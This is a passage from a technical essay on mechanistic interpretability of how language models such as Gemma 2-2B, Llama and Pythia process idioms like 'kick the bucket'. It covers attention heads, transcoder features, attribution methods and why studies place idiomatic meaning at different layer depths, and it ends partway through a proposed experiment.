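All six idioms that use (2,0) consist of a verb or preposition, then "the" or "your", then a noun. The other two idioms have different forms. In "a piece of cake", the noun "cake" depends on "of", and in "rocket science", the first noun modifies the second. So (2,0) may connect a noun with the verb or preposition that governs it, whether or not the phrase is an idiom. Distance alone can't explain the pattern, since "piece" is also two words before "cake".

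This is an interpretation of Gomes's table that he does not make himself. If the two idioms without (2,0) were picked at random from the eight, the chance of getting this pair would be 1 in 28. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who looks through eight rows for a pattern will probably find one. The two dashes are also weak evidence, because ACDC can discard a head when another head has the same function.

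Some heads do have grammatical roles of this kind. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found a head in BERT in which 86.8% of direct objects attended most to their verb. Always guessing the word two places back would have been right 40.0% of the time. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses this kind of guess as a baseline and calls a head syntactic only if it does at least 10% better. Gomes attributes two other heads in the circuit for "kicked the bucket" to a general process that detects "the" followed by a noun.

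Early layers also join tokens outside idioms. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-2's weights to show that the model's first attention layer favours nearby, related tokens, such as those that make up a word or phrase. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that layers 1 and 2 of Llama2-7B attend more to the earlier pieces of a word split into several tokens than to the tokens before an unsplit word. Gomes found the exchange between idiom words in almost the same layers.

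A purely grammatical head should treat "missed the boat" and "missed the sailboat" alike, but the query-key products fall sharply for three of the four idioms when the noun changes. Perhaps head (2,0) responds to familiar pairs of words in this construction, including literal ones such as "kicked" and "ball".

Gomes ran no literal phrases through the search, so his results can't decide between these explanations. An experiment with six kinds of phrase could:

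| | Verb or preposition, determiner, noun | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom | kicked the bucket | a piece of cake |
| Familiar literal phrase | kicked the ball | a cup of tea |
| Unfamiliar literal phrase | kicked the basket | a cup of sand |

If head (2,0) is specific to idioms, it should matter mainly in the first row. If it helps process the construction, it should matter throughout the first column. If it responds to familiar word pairs, it should matter in the first two rows, though perhaps only in the first column.

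Literal phrases rarely have a short paraphrase without shared words, so the experiment needs a different score. We can replace the first key word to get a corrupted phrase, for example "lifted the bucket", and measure how much of that word's effect on the last token passes through the head:

$$R = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_I - \mathbf{x}_P) \cdot (\mathbf{x}_I - \mathbf{x}_C)}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_I - \mathbf{x}_C \rVert^2}$$

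All three vectors come from the last token at layer $L$. $\mathbf{x}_I$ is from the original phrase, and $\mathbf{x}_C$ is from the corrupted one. $\mathbf{x}_P$ is from the original phrase, but with head (2,0)'s output at the last token replaced by its output from the corrupted run. $R$ is 0 if patching the head changes nothing along $\mathbf{x}_I - \mathbf{x}_C$, and 1 if it removes the first word's whole effect. Testing a variant with an extra word, such as "kicked the proverbial bucket", would show whether the head attends according to grammar or just attends two tokens back.

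A second test would control where the head attends. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, did this with four GPT-2 heads that typically attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced the heads to attend only to "bed", then compared the probabilities of "blooming" and "made". They scored the results from 0, where the model behaves as if "bed" were the only noun, to 1, where it behaves as if "flower" were. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated "flower" as the subject.

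Timkey and Linzen also forced random sets of four other heads to attend in the same way. The random sets had a larger effect than the original heads in 12% of simulations on this scale, but in only 3.5% on a measure that used all possible next words. So heads with a very clear attention pattern can have a modest influence on the model's predictions. For idioms, we could force head (2,0) at "bucket" to attend only to "kicked" or only to "He", and do the same with other heads from layers 0 to 2.

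Either test should use several sentences per phrase. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits for the same task, and Gomes used only one template per idiom. The search settings also affect which circuit is found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings of another circuit-finding method and got a circuit with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.086 to the typical one, meaning the two shared fewer than 9% of the connections that appeared in either.

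### Finding the same head in another model

The label (2,0) means nothing outside Gemma 2-2B. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. If the same label appeared among the idiom heads that Oh and colleagues list for Llama 3.2-1B, that would be a coincidence.

Even retraining the same model can change which head does what. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times from different random starting points. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, these matches had an average similarity of about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. The heads that Gomes found for idioms are in early layers, so they may well have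 counterparts in a retrained model. But Bali and colleagues compared only where heads attend on general prompts, not what they output.

We could look for a counterpart of (2,0) in Llama by running the same idioms and literal phrases through both models. A good candidate head would attend from the last word to the first in the same phrases as (2,0) does, and patching it would have a similar effect on the vector at the last word.

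## Finding the MLP features that respond to the whole phrase

Since head (2,0) in Gemma 2-2B responds to "kicked the pail" much like "kicked the bucket", some other component has to distinguish the idiom from the literal phrase. MLPs are the obvious candidates because a neuron can stay inactive for either word alone and become active when both are present. The ablations by Oh and colleagues suggest that the early MLPs are involved, but they tested whole layers rather than individual features.

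### Four runs of a single unit

Suppose the vector at the current token contains evidence $u$ for "kick" and $v$ for "bucket", each either 0 or 1. The four runs behind the synergy vector cover every combination. "Kick the bucket" has both, "kick the" has only $u$, "the bucket" has only $v$, and "the" has neither. For a unit with activation $a(u,v)$, the four-run difference is

$$\Delta a = a(1,1) - a(1,0) - a(0,1) + a(0,0)$$

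The table compares three toy units. ReLU is a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| Unit | Both words | Only "kick" | Only "bucket" | Neither | $\Delta a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(u+v-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $u+v$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\min(1, u+v)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The first unit is active only for the combination. The second adds up the evidence from the two words, so it contributes nothing to the synergy vector even though its activation is highest for the full phrase. The third is active for either word, and its difference is negative because the second word adds nothing to the first. In Gemma and Llama, each neuron passes one weighted sum through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by another weighted sum. Such neurons can easily compute conjunctions, since the product $uv$ also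 has a difference of 1.

A non-zero difference shows that the unit combines the two words non-linearly, but not that it has anything to do with idioms. If $v$ stood for "ball", the first unit would treat "kick the ball" the same way.

The sign of the four-run difference is also unreliable. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) adds phrases to "this movie is" and splits their effect on a model's positivity score into these components. "Not bad" has strong positive synergy, while "horribly bad" is mostly redundant because both words already signal a bad review. Suppose the scores are −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +1 for "not bad", with a baseline of 0. The four-run difference is then 5. If "horribly" also scores −3 and "horribly bad" scores −4, the difference is 2, which is also positive. We should therefore look at all four activations,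 not just the difference.

### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The MLP's own neurons are the simplest units to examine. They account for its output exactly, but there are many of them, and most are hard to interpret. Gemma 2-2B has 239,616 neurons, with 9,216 in each of its 26 layers. In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, these neurons were active above a threshold on 10–25% of tokens.

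A sparse autoencoder replaces this dense activity with a small number of active features:

$$a_i(\mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is a vector from the model and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is its reconstruction. The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ determine when feature $i$ is active, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the fixed direction it contributes. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ resemble $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping most activations at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) achieved this sparsity by penalising the sum of the activations. Newer sets of features, often called dictionaries, limit the activations directly. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries set any activation below a learned threshold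 to zero, while those for Qwen and Llama keep only the $k$ largest. As a result, only hundreds of features out of tens of thousands or more are active at a token.

A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. This difference matters for idioms because when an autoencoder finds a feature for dying in the residual stream at "bucket", an earlier layer may have written that meaning. A transcoder feature shows what this MLP adds and which part of its input causes the addition. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to all later layers, with a separate output direction for each. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that this design greatly simplifies the map of how features affect each other.

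However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* warns that a transcoder can predict an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. For example, the transcoder might have memorised "kick the bucket" as one feature, while the MLP combines many neurons that each match part of the phrase. A proposed remedy called Jacobian matching also trains the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives, so that small changes in the input affect both outputs alike. Either way, we can replace "kick" with "lift" and check whether the transcoder's output changes as the MLP's does.

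### A feature's share of the synergy vector

The split by component extends to single features, again as a derivation and not an established method. With a transcoder, the MLP's output for span $S$ is

$$\mathbf{m}(S) = \sum_i a_i(S)\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}(S)$$

where $\mathbf{e}(S)$ is the error, the part of the output that the features don't explain. When we combine the four runs and project the result on the unit synergy vector $\hat{g}$ as before, the constant $\mathbf{b}$ cancels, which leaves

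$$s_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Delta a_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \hat{g}) + \Delta\mathbf{e} \cdot \hat{g}$$

Each feature's share is its four-run difference multiplied by how far its output direction points along the synergy vector. The features' shares and the error's share add up to the MLP's direct share. The same formula works for neurons, using the columns of the MLP's output matrix as the directions, and there is no error term. In Gemma 2, we must first divide each activation by its run's scale, as with head outputs.

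In the invented model, the MLP's direct share was 2.5 for "kick the bucket" and 0.05 for "kick the basket". Suppose a transcoder splits the output like this:

| Feature | Activations for "kick the bucket", "kick the", "the bucket", "the" | Output direction | Idiom's share | Control's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kick the bucket" | 5, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0.4) | 2.00 | 0 |
| Verb with its object | 2, 0, 0, 0 | (−0.1, 0.02) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
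| Container | 3, 0, 3, 0 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Error | – | – | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 2.50 | 0.05 |

The container feature is strongly active at "bucket" but contributes nothing, because it is just as active without "kick". The verb feature responds to a combination of words, but subtracting the control removes it. The error accounts for 18% of the MLP's share, so a report on this idiom should include that number with the top features.

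### From a ranking to a cause

The full search has five steps:

1. Calculate the share of every feature in every layer up to the one where we read the synergy vector.
2. Subtract the average share for several matched literal phrases.
3. Examine which other texts activate the highest-ranked features.
4. Ablate those features and measure the effect on the model.
5. Trace their inputs back to attention heads.

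With so many features, some will rank highly by chance, so we should measure the chosen features' shares again with new lead-in sentences.

In step 3, contrasting texts can tell us what a candidate feature for "kicked the bucket" represents:

| The feature is also active for | It may represent |
|---|---|
| "kicked the bucket and spilled the milk" | the phrase, whatever its meaning |
| "passed away" | dying |
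| "hit the sack" | idioms or informal language |
| "Red Cross" | fixed expressions |
| "kicked the ball" | a verb with its object |

A feature that is active for both the literal and idiomatic readings of "kicked the bucket" but not for "passed away" detects the phrase without representing its idiomatic meaning. It might still activate a feature that represents that meaning in a later layer, so it's worth keeping as a candidate.

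Looking only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small Pythia model that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who saw only those would think it was a neuron for German spelling.

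Very common features can also dominate a comparison. In Gemma-2-9B, features active on more than 1% of tokens accounted for 56–91% of the similarity between matching items such as mathematical statements and database terms, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026). Giving rare features more weight reduced their share to 0–6%. The four-run difference removes a common feature only if its activity stays constant, so we should also check how often each candidate is active in ordinary text.

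To ablate a feature in step 4, we subtract $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the MLP's actual output at the idiom, which leaves the other features and the error unchanged. If we replaced the whole MLP with its transcoder, we would also remove the error, and we couldn't tell whether the effect came from removing the feature or the error. We then check whether "old" becomes less likely after "he would kick the bucket because he was so", which is the more informative measure here, as it is for whole components.

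Ablating a single feature may have little effect in a large model. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a neuron for French text, the model's prediction error on French rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. So it makes sense to ablate candidates in groups as well as individually, and to compare the effects with those of ablating equally active features from the same layer.

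Step 5 is simple because the input to a feature, before the non-linear function, is a sum over everything in the residual stream:

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_c \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{c}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is component $c$'s output at this token, $\sigma$ is the normalisation scale, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ includes the normalisation's learned weights. Suppose the word "bucket" contributes 0.8, a head contributes 0.5 from "kick", and $b_i$ is −1, so the feature's activation is 0.3. Without the head, which supplies only 38% of the positive input, the sum would be −0.2 and the activation would be zero.

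Good candidates include heads that combine several tokens into a word. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) identifies one such head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. In this head, the last token of a four-token word attends most strongly to the first.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every neuron in Gemma 2-2B separately would take 239,616 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each text and one backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each activation would affect the score. If we copy activations from a source text into a target text, the estimated effect of unit $i$ on a score $M$ is

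$$\big(a_i^{\text{source}} - a_i^{\text{target}}\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\text{target}}$$

For idioms, $M$ could be the logit of "old" minus the logit of "angry", or the projection of the vector at "bucket" onto the synergy vector.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?* applied this formula to prompts about US state capitals, aiming to change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. The 100 highest-ranked neurons shifted the logits by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. One neuron in layer 19 raised Sacramento's probability from almost zero to 15.4%. The estimates were good for small groups of neurons but too high for large ones. They work well for finding candidate neurons, but we should confirm the effects by patching those neurons. Most of the tests changed neurons at the last token, where the model gives its answer, so they provide little evidence of how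 well the method finds neurons at tokens inside a phrase.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which is a poor assumption for the units we want to find. For example, a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(u+v-1.5)$ has $v=1$ at "bucket". Changing "lift" to "kick" raises $u$ from 0 to 1 and the activation from 0 to 0.5. In the "lift" text, the unit is below its threshold and the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, which is too low. In the "kick" text, the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 1, which is too high.

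Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over many small steps between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 0 over the first half of the interval and 1 over the second half, so the average is 0.5, which gives the correct effect. This requires one backward pass per step, often ten or more in total.

Integrated gradients still need a rule for dividing credit when several inputs change at once. If both $u$ and $v$ rise from 0 to 1 together in $\text{ReLU}(u+v-1)$, each gets half the credit, although neither would have any effect alone. So we can't tell from an attribution of 0.5 whether a word contributed independently or only in combination with another.

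### What attribution graphs show

An attribution graph maps how features influence each other on one text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used such graphs to predict whether a reasoning step was correct. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues developed in 2025, the graph for "he kicked the bucket" would take four steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, and add each layer's error so that the output stays the same.
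2. Hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values for this text.
3. Calculate how much every active feature adds to the input of every later one.
4. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output.

With the attention weights fixed, the path from the output of one feature to the input of the next is linear. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is therefore

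$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\mathbf{w}_t^{\top} J\,\mathbf{d}_s$$

where $J$ combines all the routes between them, including those through attention heads. For an idiom, we would look for features at "kicked" and "bucket" that both feed into a feature for the phrase, which in turn feeds into one for dying.

The graph doesn't explain why a head attended to "kicked". Suppose a head's output is its attention weight times a value, and the value is 2 for both "kick" and "lift". If the attention weight from "bucket" is 0.5 to "kick" and 0.1 to "lift", the head outputs 1.0 for the idiom and 0.2 for the literal phrase. This difference comes entirely from attention, so with the weight fixed at 0.5, replacing "kick" with "lift" would appear to change nothing.

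We don't know how much this matters for idioms. Gomes found that some queries at the last word depend on earlier words of the idiom, which a graph with fixed attention would miss. But when models reassemble a split word, almost all of the effect comes from the values that heads copy, and patching their queries, keys or attention weights makes hardly any difference. If idioms work the same way, a graph might miss less. We can test this by patching the attention weights and the values of the relevant heads separately.

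### Evidence from compounds and split words

In the absence of a feature study on idioms, the nearest evidence is about compounds, names and words that consist of several tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 compounds, such as "social security". They trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons, and tested whether these could distinguish each compound from word pairs that shared only one of its words. This is close to a four-run comparison, because a neuron had to respond to the two words together but not to either one paired with a different word. They found many individual neurons that separated a compound from these pairs almost perfectly, but these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

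The model could still recognise the compound by combining several neurons. In one layer, the sum of three neurons distinguished "social security" from every other combination of tokens almost perfectly. If three neurons were each active on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, all three would be active together on only one token in a million. A combination of neurons can therefore be specific to a phrase even if no single neuron is. Gurnee and colleagues did not ablate the compound neurons, so we don't know whether the model's predictions depend on them.

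The causal evidence is better for words that tokenizers split into pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Llama2-7B received words such as "eating" as "eat" and "ing". Normally, the vector at the last piece could be decoded as the whole word in 85% of cases. Removing the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers, reduced this to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect. This result is partly circular because the removed outputs were chosen for their resemblance to the word.

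A second experiment avoids most of this problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names had been split. Removing the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name reduced accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random ones reduced it to 74%. The model therefore seems to use the whole-word information that its MLPs write.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and MLPs more carefully. They also split single-token words and measured how closely the last piece's vector in layer 30 of Llama 2-7B resembled that of the unsplit word. They then paired words that the model reassembled well with words it reassembled poorly. The words in each pair differed only in the first piece, as in "po-or" and "err-or", or only in the last, as in "fo-lder" and "fo-od".

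When the two words differed in their first piece, copying the layer 1 attention output from the successful word to the other closed 53% of the gap between them. When they differed in their last piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last one. The evidence for the MLP's role is a little weaker, because the MLP output also contains information about the last piece, which differed between these words.

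Ordinary phrases depended much less on this attention step. For pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, while for split words it closed 50.8% on the same measure. This suggests that idioms might differ from literal phrases in a similar test, although "the cat" is a weak control for a phrase as familiar as "kicked the ball".

Three heads accounted for most of the attention effect, but their outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. The heads that move information from "kick" to "bucket" may also have large total effects while contributing little directly.

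The two studies disagree about what the MLP does next. *From Tokens to Words* describes it as retrieving the word from a stored vocabulary by combining several vectors. Busigin and Pinter favour a continuous transformation, because the similarity to the whole word changed smoothly when they multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4.

But scaling an MLP's output can't reveal a threshold inside it. Even $\text{ReLU}(u+v-1)$, which has a threshold, would produce a smoothly growing output if we multiplied its result by a growing factor. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the MLP has features for the whole phrase. To test this, we would scale the attention output that enters the MLP and record the activation of each feature. A feature for the whole phrase should stay at zero until the evidence for "kick" is strong enough.

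Busigin and Pinter found the same division between attention and MLPs in all 12 models they tested. In longer words, information also passed through the middle pieces. Disrupting the middle piece of a three-piece word reduced the similarity by up to 9%. Information about "kick" might likewise reach "bucket" partly through "the", so a search should also include features at the middle word.

It is unclear how far this carries over to idioms, because "kick" and "bucket" have separate meanings that the model needs to keep, unlike "po" and "or" in "poor". A model that fully replaced them with "die" could not interpret a sentence about a real bucket. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* provides some evidence that similar attention also joins whole words. In GPT-2's first layer, head 7 favours " sap" when the current token is "iens", as in "sapiens", but also "Michael" when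 it is "Jackson". The analysis covers only attention, so it doesn't show how the MLP processes these pairs.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found another sign that models treat names and words as units. They trained classifiers to identify nearby tokens from a single vector in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Information about the current and previous tokens disappeared quickly in the early layers at the last token of multi-token words and names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

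Feucht and colleagues mention "break a leg" as another possible unit but did not test idioms as a group. A direct test would compare how quickly information about "kicked" disappears at "bucket" and at "basket". If it disappears faster at "bucket", the model probably treats the idiom as a unit. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because the model may keep information about the individual words for the literal reading.

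### Where a feature search can fail

The dictionary may have no feature for the idiom, leaving its meaning in the reconstruction error. Training minimizes the average error, which a rare idiom hardly affects. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) shows that the error can contain information the model uses. In the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, replacing the model's vectors with an autoencoder's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions about three times as much as adding random errors of the same size.

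Claflin then trained a second model to predict the error from the active features, which removed 23% of it. Almost all of this reduction came from simple weighted sums, and only 4.5% from combinations of features. These figures are averages over ordinary text, so they provide very little evidence about idioms. The second model trained on 5 million tokens, in which an idiom that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about five times. For a particular idiom, it is better to calculate the error's share directly and, if it is large, to continue the search with neurons.

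The features we find also depend on the dictionary's size. A small dictionary might have a single feature for euphemisms about death, while a larger one has separate features for "kick the bucket" and "bite the dust". Neurons can split in a similar way as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has several for uses such as abbreviations and shouting. We should therefore repeat the search with dictionaries of different sizes. The MLP's total share stays the same, so we can compare how each dictionary divides it.

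A single idiom may also involve many features for different reasons. The model could represent "kick the bucket" with one feature for dying and another for informal language, neither specific to the phrase. Or the features may all be parts of one multidimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that some features span several dimensions and appear in a sparse autoencoder as a cluster of separate features.

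We can group features with similar output directions, add up their shares, and ablate each group together. If ablating a group of features related to dying makes "old" less likely after both "kick the bucket" and "pass away", the group probably represents the meaning the two phrases share. To find what is specific to the idiom, we would then have to look for earlier features that activate this group at "bucket" only when "kick" came before it.

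## Why studies place idiomatic meaning at different depths

Published studies disagree about which layers to search for the features behind "kick the bucket". Oh and colleagues found that the components that matter are mostly in layers 0 to 3 of Llama 3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Gomes found that the figurative meaning settles by layer 4 or 5 of Gemma 2-2B, which has 26. Both results fall in roughly the first quarter of the model's layers.

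Jansma extracted synergy vectors from each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and Pythia-1B, which has 16. He reports that the non-compositional structure emerges mainly in "middle-to-late layers". In Pythia-1B, it could start anywhere from about layer 5 upwards, so the gap between his result and the other two may be small or very large. He also reports that the structure becomes strong only late in training. This probably refers to Pythia-1B, because its developers published copies of the model from many stages of training.

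The results don't directly contradict each other, because Gomes and Oh et al. changed parts of the model and recorded what was lost, while Jansma measured what the vectors contain.

### Early recall in GPT-2 and BERT

Both circuit studies cite earlier evidence that models retrieve idioms in their first layers, from *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022). Haviv and colleagues collected 814 English idioms of at least four words, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", removed the last word of each, and tested whether two sizes each of GPT-2 and BERT could supply it. GPT-2 Medium did so for 364 idioms and GPT-2 Large for 392, which they counted as memorised.

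They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to the vector at every layer to show how likely each word would be if the model stopped there. In GPT-2 Large, the missing word started at a rank of about 3,000 and climbed to near the top by layer 20, but its probability was still below 0.1. The probability rose steeply only after that, to more than 0.6. For Wikipedia excerpts and idioms that the model got wrong, the predicted word's probability ended at about 0.2. For facts that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly, the word's rank also rose first and its probability later.

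Haviv and colleagues tested which layers of GPT-2 Medium mattered for 100 idioms the model had memorised. They switched off most of the MLP neurons in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the first layer changed the predicted word every time. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and switching off neurons in the upper layers rarely changed the prediction.

This is weaker support for layers 0 to 3 than it seems. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so a phase that lasts until layer 20 extends past the middle of the model. The experiment also measures recall of wording, and the model could complete "make a mountain out of a" with "molehill" without representing the idea of exaggeration.

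The two phases still show that the same recall looks early or late depending on the measurement. A researcher who tracked the word's probability would place the recall in the upper layers, while one who switched off MLP neurons would place it much lower. Jansma's results may differ from those of the circuit studies for a similar reason.

*How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?* (Tian, James and Son, 2023), which Oh and colleagues cite, is less informative about depth. It concludes that idioms are semantically and syntactically idiosyncratic for language models as well as for people. It compares the vectors of idiomatic and literal expressions at every layer of BERT, Multilingual BERT and DistilBERT, and examines how much the rest of the sentence attends to a word in the idiom. In these models, "kicked" can attend to "bucket", so the idiom's meaning can come together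 at any of its words. In Llama, it can't come together until the last word, so a given layer in BERT may have no counterpart there.

Dankers, Lucas and Titov studied translation models in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022). Haviv and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that these models tend to process idioms internally as single units of meaning. This is consistent with the words of an idiom merging somewhere in the model, but it doesn't show at what depth they would merge in a model that predicts the next word.

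### Literal composition also changes with depth

Guo and colleagues instead studied how well the meanings of ordinary concepts add up to the meaning of a sentence. They used 2,458 sentences labeled with the concepts each one mentions. For example, a question about an adventure film at a cinema in Newark is labeled "location", "theater name" and "genre". They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same labels, then predicted each average by adding one vector per concept, estimated from the other combinations of labels. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels.

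The table shows the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors in a six-layer sentence-embedding model. Layer 0 is the input. The last column, which is not in the original paper, gives the improvement over the shuffled labels as a percentage of the largest possible improvement.

| Layer | Correct labels | Shuffled labels | Improvement | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
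| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.11 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.11 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.11 | 66% |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.29 | 56% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that additive composition grows with depth and then drops in the top layer. The first and last columns show the same pattern, but the plain improvement is by far the largest in the top layer. Vectors in that layer are much less alike in general, so the correct labels can produce a larger improvement.

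Their conclusion about training is less secure. Between steps 20,000 and 2 million of BERT's training, the cosine for correct labels rose from 0.879 to 0.954, but the shuffled baseline also rose, from 0.772 to 0.909. The correct labels therefore achieved about the same share of the possible improvement over the baseline, 47% at the start and 49% at the end. By this measure, nearly all the learning had happened by step 20,000.

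Any profile of the synergy vector across layers or training steps depends on how we correct for general changes in the vectors. Also, if literal meanings add up better in the middle layers, literal phrases may leave smaller residues there, so idioms would stand out more clearly even if their own surplus had stopped growing. This second effect is speculative, since adding up concepts in whole sentences is not the same as combining the words of a phrase.

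### What could explain the difference

Gomes's search could not have found late heads, because it ended at layer 4 or 5. He chose that limit after comparing the sentences at every layer. Beyond it, "That was a piece of cake" became more similar to "That was easy", but so did the corrupted versions. He attributes this shared rise to the changing geometry of the vectors. Later layers could still add something that doesn't point towards "easy", such as the phrase's informal tone. But the limit can't be the whole explanation for the conflict between studies, because Oh and colleagues ablated all 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B and found almost no effect after layer 4.

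The studies also used different models, which could explain why they found idiomatic meaning at different depths. If so, the same measurement should find it early in Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.2-1B and late in Qwen3-0.6B and Pythia-1B. The classifiers of Bollepally and colleagues worked best in the later layers of Llama 3.2-1B but at the input of Gemma 3-1B. However, Oh and colleagues found early components in Llama 3.2-1B, so classifiers and ablations seem to disagree even within one model, though the classifier evidence is weak.

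The studies also differ in the text around the phrase. Gomes puts idioms into sentences, as do Oh and colleagues, while Jansma's method compares short phrases with their own spans. If he ran these with no text before them, the unusually long vectors at the start of a text could hide a small surplus in the early layers. Adding "He would" before every span should then make the surplus appear in earlier layers.

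Vectors may also get longer as each layer adds to them. Suppose that between layers 3 and 12, the vector for "kick the bucket" grows from length 20 to 100, and the synergy vector grows from 4 to 20. The synergy vector is a fifth as long as the phrase's vector at both layers, but a plot of its raw length would make it appear to emerge late. This growth can't explain a late rise in Cohen's d, which Jansma used for the embedding models. If every vector becomes five times as long, the difference between idioms and literal phrases and the spread within each group both grow fivefold, so d stays the same.

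The vector at "bucket" may keep changing after the prediction has stopped depending on those changes. The scores that Oh and colleagues used can only detect changes at the idiom that affect the next word at the end of the sentence. A late MLP could write a large surplus at "bucket" without affecting that word. Oh and colleagues did find late changes when they placed the idioms in figurative and literal contexts and applied the logit lens at the last idiom token. The attention outputs began to differ between the contexts around layer 8, and the MLP outputs around layer 10. Some of this difference may come from the model predicting the word that follows "bucket".

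Even the cutoff at layer 4 depends on the sentence. In literal contexts, ablating attention at the idiom in layers 3 to 7 made figurative words more likely and literal words less likely, so attention in those layers was still contributing to the literal reading.

Finally, later layers may amplify a small surplus that early layers wrote. The early components would then be necessary, as Oh and colleagues found, and the synergy vector would still become prominent late, as Jansma found. Haviv and colleagues observed a similar pattern, in which the right word ranked near the top of the model's predictions long before it became probable. This explanation reconciles the most evidence, but nobody has tested it on synergy vectors.

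### An experiment to separate the explanations

Pythia-1B would be a good model for this test because Jansma has already found late structure in it. The experiment could use the vector $D$ from the ablation experiments, which is the difference between the synergy vectors of "kick the bucket" and "lift the bucket". After each layer $\ell$, we would calculate its normalised length

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert D_\ell \rVert}{s_\ell}$$

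where $s_\ell$ is the average length of many phrases' vectors at that layer after we subtract their mean. Without this subtraction, a large part that all the vectors share could make $D$ look smaller than it is.

The experiment has four steps:

1. Repeat the head ablations by Oh and colleagues in Pythia-1B, and choose the heads in layers 0 to 3 that matter most for the figurative reading.
2. Calculate $r_\ell$ after every layer for several idioms, and for pairs of literal verbs such as "lift" and "move".
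3. Ablate the chosen heads at "the" and "bucket", and measure how much of the late $D$ remains in its original direction.
4. In the unablated model, replace the vectors at all the idiom's tokens after layer 8 with those from "he would lift the bucket", and check whether "old" becomes less likely at the end of the sentence.

Steps 2 and 3 distinguish three of the possibilities:

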